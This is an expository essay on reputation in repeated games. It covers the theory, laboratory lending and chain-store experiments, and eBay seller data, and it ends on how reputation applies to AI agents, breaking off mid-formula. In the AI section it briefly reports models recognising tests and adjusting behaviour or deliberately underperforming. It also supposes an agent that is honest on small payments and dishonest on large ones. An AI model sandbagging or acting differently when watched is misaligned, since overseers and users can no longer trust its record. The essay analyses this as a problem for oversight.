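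Neighbours can still work out the rule if they know what fighting costs the state. Fighting costs it 0.3 after an alarm and 1 − *x* without one. If *x* is 0.3, a fight without an alarm costs 0.7, so a state that fights a given share of the time would rather fight after alarms. Luo and Wolitzky proved that a patient state then earns almost 0.9 or more in every equilibrium. If *x* is 0.8, a fight without an alarm costs only 0.2, so a normal state would rather fight when there is no alarm. Neighbours therefore attack whenever they think the state is probably normal. At every discount factor, the state's payoff falls to 0.37, the lowest that neighbours can force on it, as the initial chance of the commitment type shrinks towards zero.

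A strategy is confound-defeating if the long-lived player strictly prefers it to every other strategy that produces the same overall frequency of each action. This preference must hold against any reply that counterparts could give without the record contradicting their beliefs. A player with such a strategy needs a reputation only for the visible frequencies. Mathematically, the strategy must be the only solution to an optimal transport problem, which pairs two fixed distributions, here the alarms and the fights, to maximize the total payoff.

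The published version of *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky 2025) gives a simple test for games in which signals and actions can each be ranked and higher actions are relatively more attractive after higher signals. The player secures its commitment payoff if and only if its best commitment never prescribes a lower action after a higher signal. The basic result also assumes that the commitment types neighbours consider possible all differ in how often they take each action. If neighbours also allow for a type that fights at random, the result still holds provided they think the type that fights only after alarms is sufficiently more likely.

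### Customers who expect too much of a committed firm

Customers who see the right signals may still misread them. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, pointed out that people may credit a central bank's low inflation to favourable conditions rather than its discipline, or a worker's good results to easy tasks. He changed one belief in the product-choice game with noisy signals. Customers are right about the normal type, but they think a commitment type would produce a good signal with probability *p* + ε, when high effort gives only *p*.

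No firm can produce good signals as often as customers expect from the commitment type. Vong concluded that, however small ε is, a sufficiently patient firm can earn hardly more in any equilibrium than it could if everyone knew its motives. With the poorest signals (2/3 and 1/3), its payoff would fall from nearly 2 to about 1. The result depends on holding ε fixed while the firm becomes patient, before ε shrinks. If ε went to zero first, the usual guarantee would return.

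The proof has three steps. A normal firm's expected reputation falls exponentially, because the record fits what customers expect of the normal type better than what they expect of the commitment type. Customers then behave almost as if they were certain that the firm was normal. Finally, Vong argues that a firm facing such customers cannot earn more than it would if they knew its motives.

However, applying Gossner's argument to the example contradicts this conclusion. With the poorest signals, ε = 0.01 and a prior of 1%, the relative entropy between the true chance of a good meal, 66.7%, and the 67.7% that customers expect from the commitment type is about 0.00023. If the firm always works hard, customers' total forecasting error over *t* meals is therefore at most 4.6 + 0.00023*t*. A customer buys the standard product only if her error is at least 0.057. So a very patient firm loses at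 most about 0.4% of its custom sales in the long run, and it earns at least 1.99 in every equilibrium.

The exponential fall in reputation lowers the floor only slightly, because the floor depends on the logarithm of the reputation, which falls by an average of only 0.00023 per meal. The same reasoning explains the result for customers who read an unreliable trade magazine.

The mistake seems to be in the last step of the proof. Customers can be nearly right on average and still make large mistakes after rare histories. For example, an exceptional run of good meals may convince them that the firm is committed, and they will then buy custom from it even if it slacks. Such runs are so rare that they add almost nothing to customers' average losses, but the prospect of one can keep a normal firm working without the frequent penalties that hold down its payoff when everyone knows its motives.

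Larger misjudgements do weaken the guarantee. The table applies the same formula to a very patient firm with the poorest signals.

| Share of good meals that customers expect from a committed firm | Floor on the firm's payoff |
|---|---|
| 66.7% (correct) | 2.00 |
| 67.7% | 1.99 |
| 70% | 1.91 |
| 75% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 1 (what the firm gets by slacking openly) |

Vong also proved that mistaken beliefs do no harm if the firm can match at least one of customers' ideas of how a committed firm performs. Suppose the commitment type works hard 60% of the time and customers again overrate the chance that high effort produces a good meal by one percentage point. They then expect good meals 53.9% of the time. A real firm can produce that rate by working hard 61.8% of the time. If it is patient, this guarantees it nearly 2.38, slightly less than the 2.4 it could earn by working hard 60% of the time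 if customers' beliefs were correct.

### Customers who do not know what the signals mean

Customers with no mistaken beliefs can be a bigger problem for the firm if they don't know how its conduct produces the signals. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, use the example of a firm that wants a reputation for environmentally friendly products. Its customers see eco-labels but don't know whether the labelling scheme is genuine.

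A simple example shows how this can keep any record from persuading customers. Under a sound scheme, the firm gets a label with probability 2/3 if it makes high effort and 1/3 if it doesn't. Under an unsound scheme, these probabilities are reversed. The firm knows which scheme applies, but customers think each is equally likely. They also think there is a 1% chance that the firm is the commitment type, and they expect a normal firm to slack.

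A firm that always works hard under the sound scheme gets labels two thirds of the time, and so does a normal firm that slacks under the unsound scheme. Both explanations fit every possible record equally well, so the firm's reputation stays at 1%. Customers always buy the standard product, and a normal firm does best to slack. It earns 1 in this equilibrium instead of nearly 2, however patient it is.

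A diner doesn't have this problem. She cares about the meal itself, so she knows what to order once she can predict the firm's meals correctly. Vong notes that this is why uncertainty about the signals does no harm in his model as long as customers consider the truth possible. A buyer of green products cares about the effort behind the label, so predicting the labels correctly isn't enough.

Deb and Ishii found that reputations work again if customers allow for a more elaborate commitment type. This type switches between actions that teach customers how the signals work and the action it wants them to trust. It has to return to the teaching actions infinitely often, since a long demonstration at the start is generally not enough. The firm must also have, for each pair of schemes, an action that produces signals under one that no action could produce under the other. The two effort levels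 in the example don't meet this condition, but a stricter test that products could pass only under a sound scheme might.

Even customers who are sure what a firm will do may not know how to respond. In *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (Pei 2021), a firm knows something lasting about its product that determines what customers should buy. In one example, customers choose among a good product and two mediocre ones, and the good one is worth buying in only one of three hidden states. If the commitment type always exerts high effort, a patient firm in that state earns at least 1. If the commitment type occasionally exerts slightly less effort, like an ethical firm whose worker is sometimes ill, there is an equilibrium in which the firm earns only ½, however patient it is.

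In that equilibrium, a firm in one of the other two states starts with high effort, and a firm in the other starts with slightly less. Customers buy a mediocre product from the start. Whichever effort level they see first makes one of these firms more likely relative to the commitment type, and customers keep buying the mediocre product that suits that firm's state. From then on, both firms copy the commitment type exactly, so customers learn nothing more. If customers' best choice did not depend on the hidden state, such a small change in the commitment type would barely affect the guarantee.

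### A counterpart who also looks ahead

Unlike these one-time customers, a supplier's regular buyer may fear how the supplier will react to her choices. Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from the economist Klaus Schmidt in which this fear prevents a perfect record from having any effect. The long-lived player chooses a row, its partner chooses a column, and both see every choice.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
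|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

A short-lived partner who expected Top would choose Left, and both players would get 10. The long-lived partner believes there is an 80% chance that the player is normal, a 10% chance that it is a type that always plays Top, and a 10% chance that it is an enforcer. The enforcer plays Top as long as the partner alternates between Left and Right, and plays Bottom forever once the partner breaks that pattern.

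In one equilibrium, the player always plays Top and the partner alternates, which gives the partner 9.5 on average. If the partner always chose Left, it would get 10 against a player who is not the enforcer and at most 1 against the enforcer, for an expected payoff of at most 9.1. A patient partner therefore keeps alternating and never learns whether the threat is real. The player earns only 1.5 on average, even though its record is perfect and the partner correctly expects Top in every period.

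Schmidt showed that the fear disappears when the player's best commitment already gives the partner the lowest payoff anyone can force on it. A player who is much more patient than its partner then secures its commitment payoff. In the chain-store game, a competitor who expects a fight stays out and gets 0, and no punishment could give it less. In the product-choice game, by contrast, a customer who faces constant high effort gets 3, and the firm could push her down to 1, so she has something to lose by upsetting it. When the partner is also long-lived, a reputation for toughness is therefore easier to guarantee than one for good service.

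Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas found a weaker lower bound on the player's payoff that applies more widely. It holds because a partner will not forever accept less than it can secure for itself. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, suppose coordination pays 3 to the one who gets its preferred outcome and 1 to the other. The partner can then secure ¾ whatever the player does. If the player insists on its favourite outcome, the partner must go along at least three quarters of the time to get that much. This guarantees a sufficiently patient player 2¼, compared with its commitment payoff of 3.

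Noise in the player's view of the partner's actions can restore the full guarantee. Celentani, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer studied games in which the player sees only a noisy signal of what the partner did, and any signal can follow any action. In Schmidt's example, the partner would then sometimes seem to have broken the pattern when it hadn't. An enforcer would respond with Bottom, so a player who responded with Top even once would prove that it was not an enforcer.

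The player can even earn more than its usual commitment payoff, because it can build a reputation for a strategy of rewards and punishments. Evans and Thomas showed that, without noise, the player can secure nearly the highest payoff that still gives the partner what it can guarantee itself. This holds if the partner thinks the player might be a type that punishes each lapse for longer than the last, and if both are patient but the player far more so. Mailath and Samuelson caution that it is harder to argue that partners would think of such complicated types.

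These results all need the player to be much more patient than its partner. An equally patient partner may be willing to give up a lot now to find out whether the player will carry out its threats or promises, and the player may then lose more by building a reputation than it gains. Cripps and Thomas showed that when both players see each other's actions, any feasible payoff that gives each player at least its secure level can occur in equilibrium, outside some special classes of game, as Atakan and Ekmekci (2009) summarise the result in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*. The partner may fear another commitment type, as in Schmidt's example, or what a normal player will do once it has shown that it is normal.

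In *Reputation in Repeated Moral Hazard Games*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2014) proved that noise can help a player even when the partner is equally patient. In their model, the partner sees the player's actions exactly, but the player sees only noisy signals of the partner's. The player is guaranteed the highest payoff that leaves the partner at least its secure level, provided the partner gives some probability to the player being a suitable commitment type.

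One example is an employer whose worker would rather shirk. The employer needs a reputation for reviewing results over long periods and, when they fall short, withholding rewards for twice as long. Because results are noisy, a worker who doesn't shirk sometimes fails a review, and the resulting loss disappears only if the reviews keep getting more accurate.

The result covers only some games, and the product-choice game is not one of them. In that game, the firm's highest possible payoff is 2⅔, which it would get by working hard a third of the time while the customer always bought custom. The customer would average exactly 1, which she can get anyway by buying standard, so at that payoff the firm cannot reward her for cooperating.

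The result also fails if each player is unsure of the other's type. Some asymmetry between the players is unavoidable, because they usually cannot both receive their commitment payoffs at once. Mailath and Samuelson note that the guarantees weaken as the two sides become more alike. They are strongest against a counterpart who plays only once, weaker against one who plays repeatedly but is less patient, and weakest against one who is equally patient.

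## Do people build reputations and then spend them?

The theories so far predict different patterns of conduct over time. A long-lived player may work hard forever, wear its reputation away slowly, build and exploit it in cycles, or behave well until the end of the game is near. Economists have looked for these patterns in laboratory games, where they set the payoffs and types, and in online markets, where sellers have long rating histories.

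### Eight loans in a laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had one subject seek loans from eight lenders in turn. Each lender chose whether to lend, the borrower then repaid or defaulted, and every later lender knew what had happened. The experimenters set payoffs so that most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but a known share, 33% in some sessions and 10% in others, earned more by repaying. These honest borrowers represent the commitment type. The table shows the payoffs in the 33% sessions, in experimental money, as listed in David Schmidt's thesis *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (1994), which reanalysed the data.

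| | Lender | Ordinary borrower |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender refuses** | 10 | 10 |
| **Lender lends, borrower repays** | 40 | 60 |
| **Lender lends, borrower defaults** | −100 | 150 |

If the chance of repayment is *x*, a loan earns the lender 40*x* − 100(1 − *x*) on average. Refusing earns 10, so lending is worthwhile only if *x* is at least 11/14, or 79%. In the eighth round, an ordinary borrower has no later lender to impress and defaults, so the lender needs the borrower's reputation to be at least 79%. In the seventh round, an ordinary borrower repays just often enough for a repayment to raise the reputation to 79%, so a lender will lend if the reputation is at least 0.79², or 62%. Each earlier round multiplies the requirement by 0.79 again, which gives 49% in round six, 38% in round five and 30% in round four.

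A starting reputation of 33% is therefore enough for a loan in round four but not in round five. Ordinary borrowers should repay every loan for three rounds and then start to default. The table gives the chance that an ordinary borrower who has always repaid defaults on the next loan. The last column adds a correction that Camerer and Weigelt proposed after seeing their results.

| Round | Lenders expect 33% honest borrowers | Lenders also expect 17% of ordinary borrowers to act honestly |
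|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 35% | 15% |
| 6 | 42% | 42% |
| 7 | 56% | 56% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Play roughly followed this pattern. Ordinary borrowers repaid at first, and defaults became more frequent in almost every later round. But they repaid more often and later into the game than they would in equilibrium. Some lenders also lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, although under the rules only an ordinary borrower would default.

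Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment with a "homemade prior", the belief lenders bring to the laboratory that some people repay whatever the payoffs. If lenders think that 17% of ordinary borrowers are like this, the starting reputation in the 33% sessions is 44%, and the first defaults should come in round five. The 17% figure fitted both designs. They then ran sessions with no induced honest borrowers, and about 17% fitted again.

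### How solid the homemade prior is

Camerer and Weigelt used little of the data for their 17% estimate. They found the first round with a significant number of defaults and calculated what belief would make that round the first risky one. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested the theory more stringently by changing the payoffs. They first repeated the 33% design with six rounds and found much the same behaviour. Then they lowered what an ordinary borrower earns by defaulting.

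In the risky rounds, an ordinary borrower must be indifferent between repaying and defaulting. Defaulting gains 90 at once, and a loan in the next round is worth 140 more to the borrower than a refusal, so lenders must lend with probability 90/140, or 64%, after a repayment. If a default paid only 100, the probability would be 40/90, or 44%. The theory therefore makes the odd prediction that lenders will lend less often when default is less tempting. It also predicts that borrowers will behave as before, because their default rates depend only on the lenders' payoffs. Neither prediction held. Behaviour changed, but not in the predicted direction, and Ochs and Neral showed that no homemade prior of the Camerer and Weigelt kind could make the theory fit the results. Their data also implied a homemade prior of a different size from Camerer and Weigelt's.

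David Schmidt points out other differences in their design. One lender faced the same borrower for all six rounds, so lenders had a reason to experiment. The experimenters also repaid loans automatically for honest borrowers, which made a default even clearer proof that the borrower was not the honest type.

The theory had similarly mixed success in the chain-store game. In Jung, Kagel and Levin's *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994), one subject played the established firm against eight entrants in turn. Established firms that would have earned more by sharing the market often fought every early entrant, whether or not the experimenters had included some firms that preferred to fight. This contradicts Selten's backward reasoning. But the results also contradicted several predictions of the equilibrium with uncertain types, and homemade priors did not explain the discrepancies.

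David Schmidt fitted competing models to all the lending data. Each model treated some share of moves as coin tosses, so a large share means a poor fit. In the sessions without induced honest borrowers, the standard theory predicts no lending, and its best fit treated every move as a coin toss. When the model allowed lenders to hold homemade priors, meaning a belief that some ordinary borrowers would behave honestly, the share fell to 48% in the first third of the rounds. It was 19% in the last third, so subjects evidently needed practice. In that last third, the model fitted slightly better still if it assumed the lenders' belief was correct.

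He also tried a model in which everyone knows that any move may be a slip, as when a cheque gets lost in the post. In the lending game, a default then no longer proves that a borrower is ordinary. If one move in ten is replaced by a coin toss, a borrower's reputation falls from 90% to 32% after a default that an ordinary borrower would certainly have chosen. Without slips, it falls to zero. The possibility of slips therefore makes it reasonable for lenders to forgive a good customer once. Some of these models fitted well, but the homemade prior or slip rate they needed varied between designs.

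So subjects bring some trust with them, but nobody has found a fixed number for how much. Even a rough figure matters for the theory of noisy records. With the poorest signals, a diligent cook whose reputation starts at 17% can expect to lose at most about 31 custom sales, compared with 81 if it starts at 1%.

### Showing people the past

Experimenters can also hold the game fixed and change what players know about each other's earlier play. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes two such experiments. In one, by Keser, subjects could hand money to a stranger, which increased the total but let the stranger keep an unfair share. Subjects trusted more and returned more when they knew each other's past choices. In the other, by Bolton and colleagues, buyers decided whether to send money and sellers decided whether to ship. Information about past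 play again raised both trust and honesty, though not to the level reached when the same pair met repeatedly.

Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, varied whether short-lived players could see the long-lived player's past choices, in a game where a visible record can in theory help or hurt. The record seldom hurt, and it helped less than theory suggests. When concern for reputation conflicted with concern for the other person, concern for the other person easily outweighed it. That weakens the bad-reputation argument as a description of people. Many real surgeons would presumably perform the necessary operation that Ely and Välimäki's surgeon avoids. The finding also matters for good reputations, because a subject who treats strangers well out of kindness looks just like one who does so to protect a record.

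*Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports that long-lived partners tested reputation builders much more often than short-lived partners did, both in a chain-store game and in a game between buyers and sellers. In equilibrium, it makes no difference whether the reputation builder faces one long-lived partner or a series of short-lived ones. But reputation builders were more predictable than the equilibrium requires, so a test gave the partner useful information about the next round. A long-lived partner can use that information later, while a one-time customer takes the risk of testing and only other customers benefit. A market of one-time customers may therefore test its sellers too little.

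### A chance to repair the damage

Theories of lasting reputation need something to renew doubt about the player, and a company that reforms after a scandal renews it openly. *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2026) tested how the prospect of reform affects conduct beforehand. Each round paired one subject running a firm with one customer for two periods. The firm could use a safe method, which always made a good worth 1,000 experimental francs, or save 60 francs with a method that made a worthless good 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, cutting corners went unnoticed. Either a quarter or an eighth of the firms could only use the safe method, and customers knew the share.

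In a market where an eighth of firms are committed, an owner-run firm that behaves well in the first period can expect 118 francs in the second. Without reform, a firm caught cutting corners closes, so cheating leaves it with 5% of that, or 6 francs. The loss of 112 francs outweighs the 60 it saves. If an exposed firm can instead try to reform, which costs 10 francs and has a one-in-ten chance of success, cheating leaves it with 80 francs on average. The loss is then 38 francs, less than the 60 it saves, so the firm should sometimes cheat. If a quarter of firms are committed, the loss under reform is 151 francs, and the firm should behave well.

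Subjects did not match the model's exact predictions, but their behaviour shifted in the predicted direction. Many firms behaved well in the first period, and customers anticipated firms' conduct fairly accurately and paid less to those that had been caught cheating. The chance to reform made cheating more likely. Noe and colleagues also gave some firms a hired manager who lost the job if caught. In their model this restores much of the incentive to behave well, because a manager who cheats gains nothing from the firm's later reform. Where the model predicted more cheating in owner-run firms, subjects did cheat significantly more.

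The experiment fixed the firm's second-period conduct at the equilibrium, in which an uncommitted operator always cuts corners. It therefore tests whether people build a reputation, but not whether they spend it. It is also a weak test of noise, because a worthless good proves that the firm cheated.

### What an established name is worth on eBay

Resnick and colleagues ran the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system. One of them, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards, with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. Over twelve weeks he sold matched pairs of lots under his own name and seven new identities, randomly assigning the lots in each pair to the sellers. The service was the same throughout, so any difference in results came from what buyers saw.

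The established name sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new names. It did better in 81 of the 198 pairs, worse in 58, and the same in the rest. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more. The estimate is rough, since the 95% range runs from about −1% to 19%.

Even an 8% premium can deter a good deal of cheating by a busy seller. Someone who takes the money and ships nothing gains about the price of one lot. If that ended the premium, the seller would lose the same amount over about twelve later sales, and this dealer listed dozens of lots a week. The deterrent works only if one bad sale ruins the seller's reputation. Part of the premium also reflects lower prices for newcomers. A seller with a bad record can register again under a new name, so buyers have reason to be wary of every new seller, honest or not.

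A second experiment examined that cost. The researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two negative ratings, saying that the goods were not as described. They then compared these sellers with similar ones that had only positive ratings, over 35 more matched pairs. The negative ratings did not change what buyers would pay, which surprised the researchers.

A single bad rating may have lowered prices too little for the experiment to detect. In an earlier sample of eBay sales, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no neutral or negative ones drew a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for those with exactly one earlier neutral or negative rating. The risk more than tripled but rose by less than two percentage points, which is worth little on a lot that costs about $13. The main experiment estimated an 8% premium imprecisely even with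 198 pairs, so 35 pairs would be too few to detect an effect of 2%.

Studies that compare existing sellers have mixed results. Of fifteen that Resnick and colleagues reviewed, most found that a better record raised prices or sales, but three found no effect of positive ratings. Some effects were large. In one market for collectible coins, having three negative ratings rather than two was associated with an 11% lower price. Sellers with better records may also write better listings, answer emails sooner and stock better goods, and a researcher who sees only the website will attribute the effects of all these to the rating.

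### The first bad rating, and the last weeks

Testing whether sellers spend their reputations requires following the same sellers over time. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, built histories of individual eBay sellers from their feedback. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and those who left received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average.

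The fall in sales looks far larger than anything in the postcard experiment. Differences in the goods and the sellers may explain part of the gap. But the seller's conduct and listings could also change after a bad rating in the market, whereas they stayed the same in the experiment. A discouraged seller may list fewer items, or a seller whose business is already in trouble may collect complaints as sales fall. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from sellers rather than from buyers' reaction to the rating.

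Later complaints may arrive faster because a seller who has lost a spotless record has less to protect and takes less care. Buyers may also complain more readily once somebody else has. The pattern is hard to reconcile with reputation cycles inside a single identity. In the models with a short visible record, a firm works harder after a lapse, so complaints should become rarer after a bad rating.

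Sellers may still build and spend reputations repeatedly by changing identities. An earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), also titled *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, argues that sellers with poor records leave and may come back under a new name. It also argues that good sellers gain from starting as buyers, because eBay counted ratings from purchases and sales towards the same score. A seller could build up a record through cheap purchases and then spend it on sales. The cross-sectional and panel data broadly agree with the model, but they do not show how many departing sellers returned.

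The complaints before an exit are consistent with sellers exploiting their reputations shortly before they leave, as borrowers do in the last rounds of the lending game. Illness, bankruptcy or a bad batch of stock would produce the same pattern, but in those cases the complaints would cause the exit.

### Ratings that are nearly always good

Market studies use ratings, which are a poor measure of conduct. Resnick and colleagues report that sellers on eBay received negative feedback only 1% of the time and buyers 2%. About half of buyers left feedback, although they gained nothing by it. A positive rating worked like a thank-you after a pleasant exchange. Buyers who also sell had another reason to rate kindly, since a good rating may bring one in return.

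Buyers' reluctance to complain slows learning about sellers. Suppose that careful sellers disappoint 2% of buyers and careless ones 20%. If every disappointed buyer complains, a careless seller's record takes about 15 sales on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the seller is careless. If only one in ten complains, it takes about 163. Inflated ratings therefore reduce the penalty for a lapse and let an undeserved good reputation last longer.

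Ratings can still distinguish between sellers when complaints are rare. In the sample with the short records, sellers with 500 or more positive ratings received no neutral or negative ratings in 658 sales, although they had the most room to lapse because one complaint would barely change their scores. Zero in 658 is consistent with a true complaint rate of up to about half a per cent, so the established sellers may have been only a little better than the newcomers. The careless sellers may also have already left.

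### Which pattern the evidence supports

People clearly build reputations in every laboratory design above, including those in which no subject had an induced reason to be honest. They also spend them when they can see the end coming. The complaints eBay sellers receive before they exit fit that pattern but don't prove it. Subjects behave well for longer than self-interest explains, probably because some of them prefer to. The theories require some commitment types, and a few ordinary people seem to behave like them.

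The slow decay of reputation under noise remains almost untested. Cripps and colleagues' theorem concerns a player whose lapses are hard to tell apart from honest accidents over hundreds or thousands of periods. The laboratory games lasted two to eight periods, and a default or a worthless good exposed the player at once. Subjects also knew when the game would end, which is enough for any of the theories to predict that they would spend their reputations. Online markets are noisy and long-running, but researchers can't see the seller's effort or, usually, whether the account has changed hands. Long records also come only from sellers who stayed, who may not be representative.

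Better data would measure conduct separately from ratings, for example through test purchases from the same sellers over several years, and would record every change of owner. If reputations decay, buyers' trust in sellers who are free to cheat should fade as their records lengthen. If they cycle, lapses should be most common when a record is cleanest and rarer just after a complaint. A platform could also show randomly chosen buyers a shorter record and see whether sellers lapse more once an old complaint drops out of view.

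Such tests need large samples. Telling a complaint rate of 1% from one of 1.5% takes about 7,700 rated sales in each group, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference). Test purchases would show more lapses than buyers report. If they uncovered faults in 10% of sales in one group and 15% in the other, about 680 purchases in each group would be enough.

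## Does an AI agent's record belong to one lasting actor?

The postcard dealer on eBay earned his own record and collected the premium that came with it. Every model so far relies on that link, because a long-lived player gives up a gain today only if the same player will earn more later. With an AI agent, a software system built on an AI model that acts and transacts for a person or firm, several parties share that role. The program that does the work may stop existing when the job ends, while someone else sets its instructions and collects the fees.

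### Who gains from restraint

Four parties could count as the long-lived player. In the table, "weights" means the numbers inside a model, set during training, that determine how it responds.

| Candidate | How long it lasts | Does it collect later fees? | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance (one copy of the program at work on a task) | Usually until the task ends | No | Each step of the task |
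| Model version (one fixed set of weights) | Until the developer withdraws it | No | Tendencies that all its copies share |
| Operator (the person or firm that runs the agent) | As long as the business | Yes | Instructions, tools, choice of model, and the name |
| Developer (the company that trains the model) | As long as the company | Yes, from every operator that pays for the model | Training and updates |

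A running instance has no later customers of its own. If it cared only about its own earnings, its discount factor would be zero, and it would cheat like a borrower in the last round of the lending game. When it behaves well, it does so because of its training and instructions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most current agents arguably have no goals that conflict with their users' instructions. They expect this to change as agents come to act for many people and organisations whose aims others don't know.

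A model version lasts longer, but it doesn't benefit from a good record either. Its patience matters only if its copies work together toward shared aims. If they did, a published withdrawal date would act like the known last town in the chain-store game.

The operator fits the theory best, since it collects the fees and can make the agent more or less careful. It may also be extremely patient, because software can serve so many customers in a short time. Suppose an operator gives next year's earnings 95% of the weight of this year's, and its agent serves one customer a minute. The discount factor from one customer to the next is then about 0.9999999. But if complaints take a week to appear in the record, the agent can cheat about 10,000 customers before the first warning. The relevant period is then a week, and the discount factor is about 0.999. Even this lower discount factor would guarantee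 a firm a payoff of 1.84 in the product-choice game with the poorest signals and a 1% prior.

The developer also has a long horizon, and a scandal in one market can cost it sales in others. But it gains very little from any single honest transaction. Customers who see only the operator's name may not know which model it uses, and when a job goes wrong they can't easily tell whether the model or its instructions caused the failure.

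The main weakness of an AI agent's reputation is therefore that its operator can change the system behind the name or abandon the name. Impatience is unlikely to matter as much.

### Frozen weights as a commitment type

The payoff guarantee requires customers to give some probability to the seller being a commitment type, one that follows the same rule however tempting the job. It is hard to say what kind of person that would be, but an operator can create something close to a literal commitment type by freezing an agent's weights, instructions and tools.

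An operator could even prove that it has committed to one program. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger. The standard includes a registry for proofs about an agent, such as a report from secure hardware. If such a report showed which program was running, and the operator could not replace that program, the operator would have bound itself as firmly as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet.

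*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) distinguishes learning about a trait that a seller cannot change from predicting what a seller will choose to do. Its example of the first is a film, whose reviews help later viewers decide whether to watch it but don't affect its quality. A consultant who may slack off is an example of the second. A frozen agent is like the film, so it can't build a good record and then exploit it by behaving worse. The theorem that reputations fade under noise also isn't a problem here, because customers eventually learn the agent's true type, which is what they wanted to know.

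Households that run copies of the same frozen agent can pool their evidence about it. In the earlier example of careful and careless sellers, who disappoint 2% and 20% of buyers, a careless seller's record took about 15 sales to reach odds of 100 to 1. A household whose agent does one job a week would need 15 weeks to collect that much evidence, but a thousand households sharing their results would need only two and a half hours. Telling a complaint rate of 1% from one of 1.5% took about 7,700 sales in each group. At one job a week per household, that many sales would take the thousand households about eight weeks and a single household almost 150 years.

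Pooling operators' records weakens their incentive to behave well where they still control part of an agent's conduct. If a thousand operators use the same model and customers judge them all by one shared record, an operator that tells its agent to cut corners bears about a thousandth of the damage to that record. To restore the incentive, customers would need to score the model and the operator separately, which takes far more data on each operator.

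An agent with a fixed rule can also behave differently in different situations. For example, its rule might be to handle small payments honestly and large ones dishonestly, and ten thousand small payments would not reveal this. Tomašev and colleagues point to experiments in which leading models recognised that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour, or deliberately underperformed. Those were controlled settings, but they show why a record gathered under observation may be a poor guide to conduct elsewhere. In the terms of the earlier theorems, identification fails because two agents with very different rules can produce the same signals in every situation the record covers.

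### Updates under an unchanged name

Most operators will not keep their agents on a fixed model, since newer models do better work. When the developer updates the model, an agent's conduct can change while customers still see the same name. This resembles type replacement but differs from it in ways that matter to customers.

In the theory, type replacement happens by chance, regardless of the record. An operator, however, chooses when to switch models, and can move to a cheaper one just after its record has become strong. That switch counts in the theory as low effort by a normal type. A customer who blames the resulting failures on a chance change of type will forgive the operator too easily.

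A restaurant's previous owner may not care what happens after the sale, but an operator that updates its agent keeps collecting the fees, so it has a reason to test the new version before customers use it.

In the replacement models, a newcomer's type is drawn independently of the old owner's, so the old owner's record is no evidence about the newcomer. A new version of an AI model usually has much in common with the old one, so the old version's record keeps some of its value, though it is hard to judge from outside how much. Small changes to an agent can matter more than a new model version. For example, an agent that keeps the same weights but gains the ability to make payments can cause kinds of losses that were not possible when it built its record.

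An update can also reach every copy on the same day, whereas restaurants change hands one at a time. If an update made careful agents careless, a thousand pooled records would show it almost at once. But customers would have no unaffected copy to turn to, so the damage might spread just as fast.

Operators could publish a version number with each rating. Customers could then give less weight to ratings of older versions. But each new version would start with a short record, and an operator would have less reason to protect a record that it could not carry forward to the next version.

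### Names that an operator can drop

An operator can also escape a bad record by registering again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention a woman who told false stories of illness and abuse in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to another group under a new identity and did it again. They ask how much cooperation can survive when anyone can start over under a new identity.

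In their game, a large population meets in random pairs each period, and each player can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each period a fixed share of players, α, leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everybody can look up what each name has done, and anybody can take a new name at no cost.

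If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had broken the rules in the previous period, and nearly everyone would cooperate all the time. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat gains 1 today and returns tomorrow as a newcomer whom everybody trusts. Players could instead agree to stop cooperating for good after anyone cheats, but then a single malicious player or accidental mistake would end cooperation for the whole population.

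A convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" survives when players can change their names. When a newcomer meets a veteran with a clean record, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats. Players who keep their names go through this only once. Anyone who breaks the convention and takes a new name has to go through it again, which gives players a reason to behave.

The size of the dues follows from the gain of 1 that they must outweigh. Take α = 0.1, so that players stay for ten periods on average, and let veterans cheat newcomers with probability *x*. A veteran who cheats and changes names is still present in the next period with probability 0.9. As a newcomer, he meets a veteran 90% of the time and then gets −1 instead of 1 with probability *x*. He also loses the chance to cheat a newcomer himself, which would bring him an extra 1 with probability *x* in the other 10% of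 meetings. Changing names therefore costs him

0.9 × (0.9 × 2*x* + 0.1 × *x*) = 1.71*x*,

so *x* has to be at least 0.58.

Whenever a veteran cheats a newcomer, the veteran gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2, so the population as a whole loses 1. The average payoff per period falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α),

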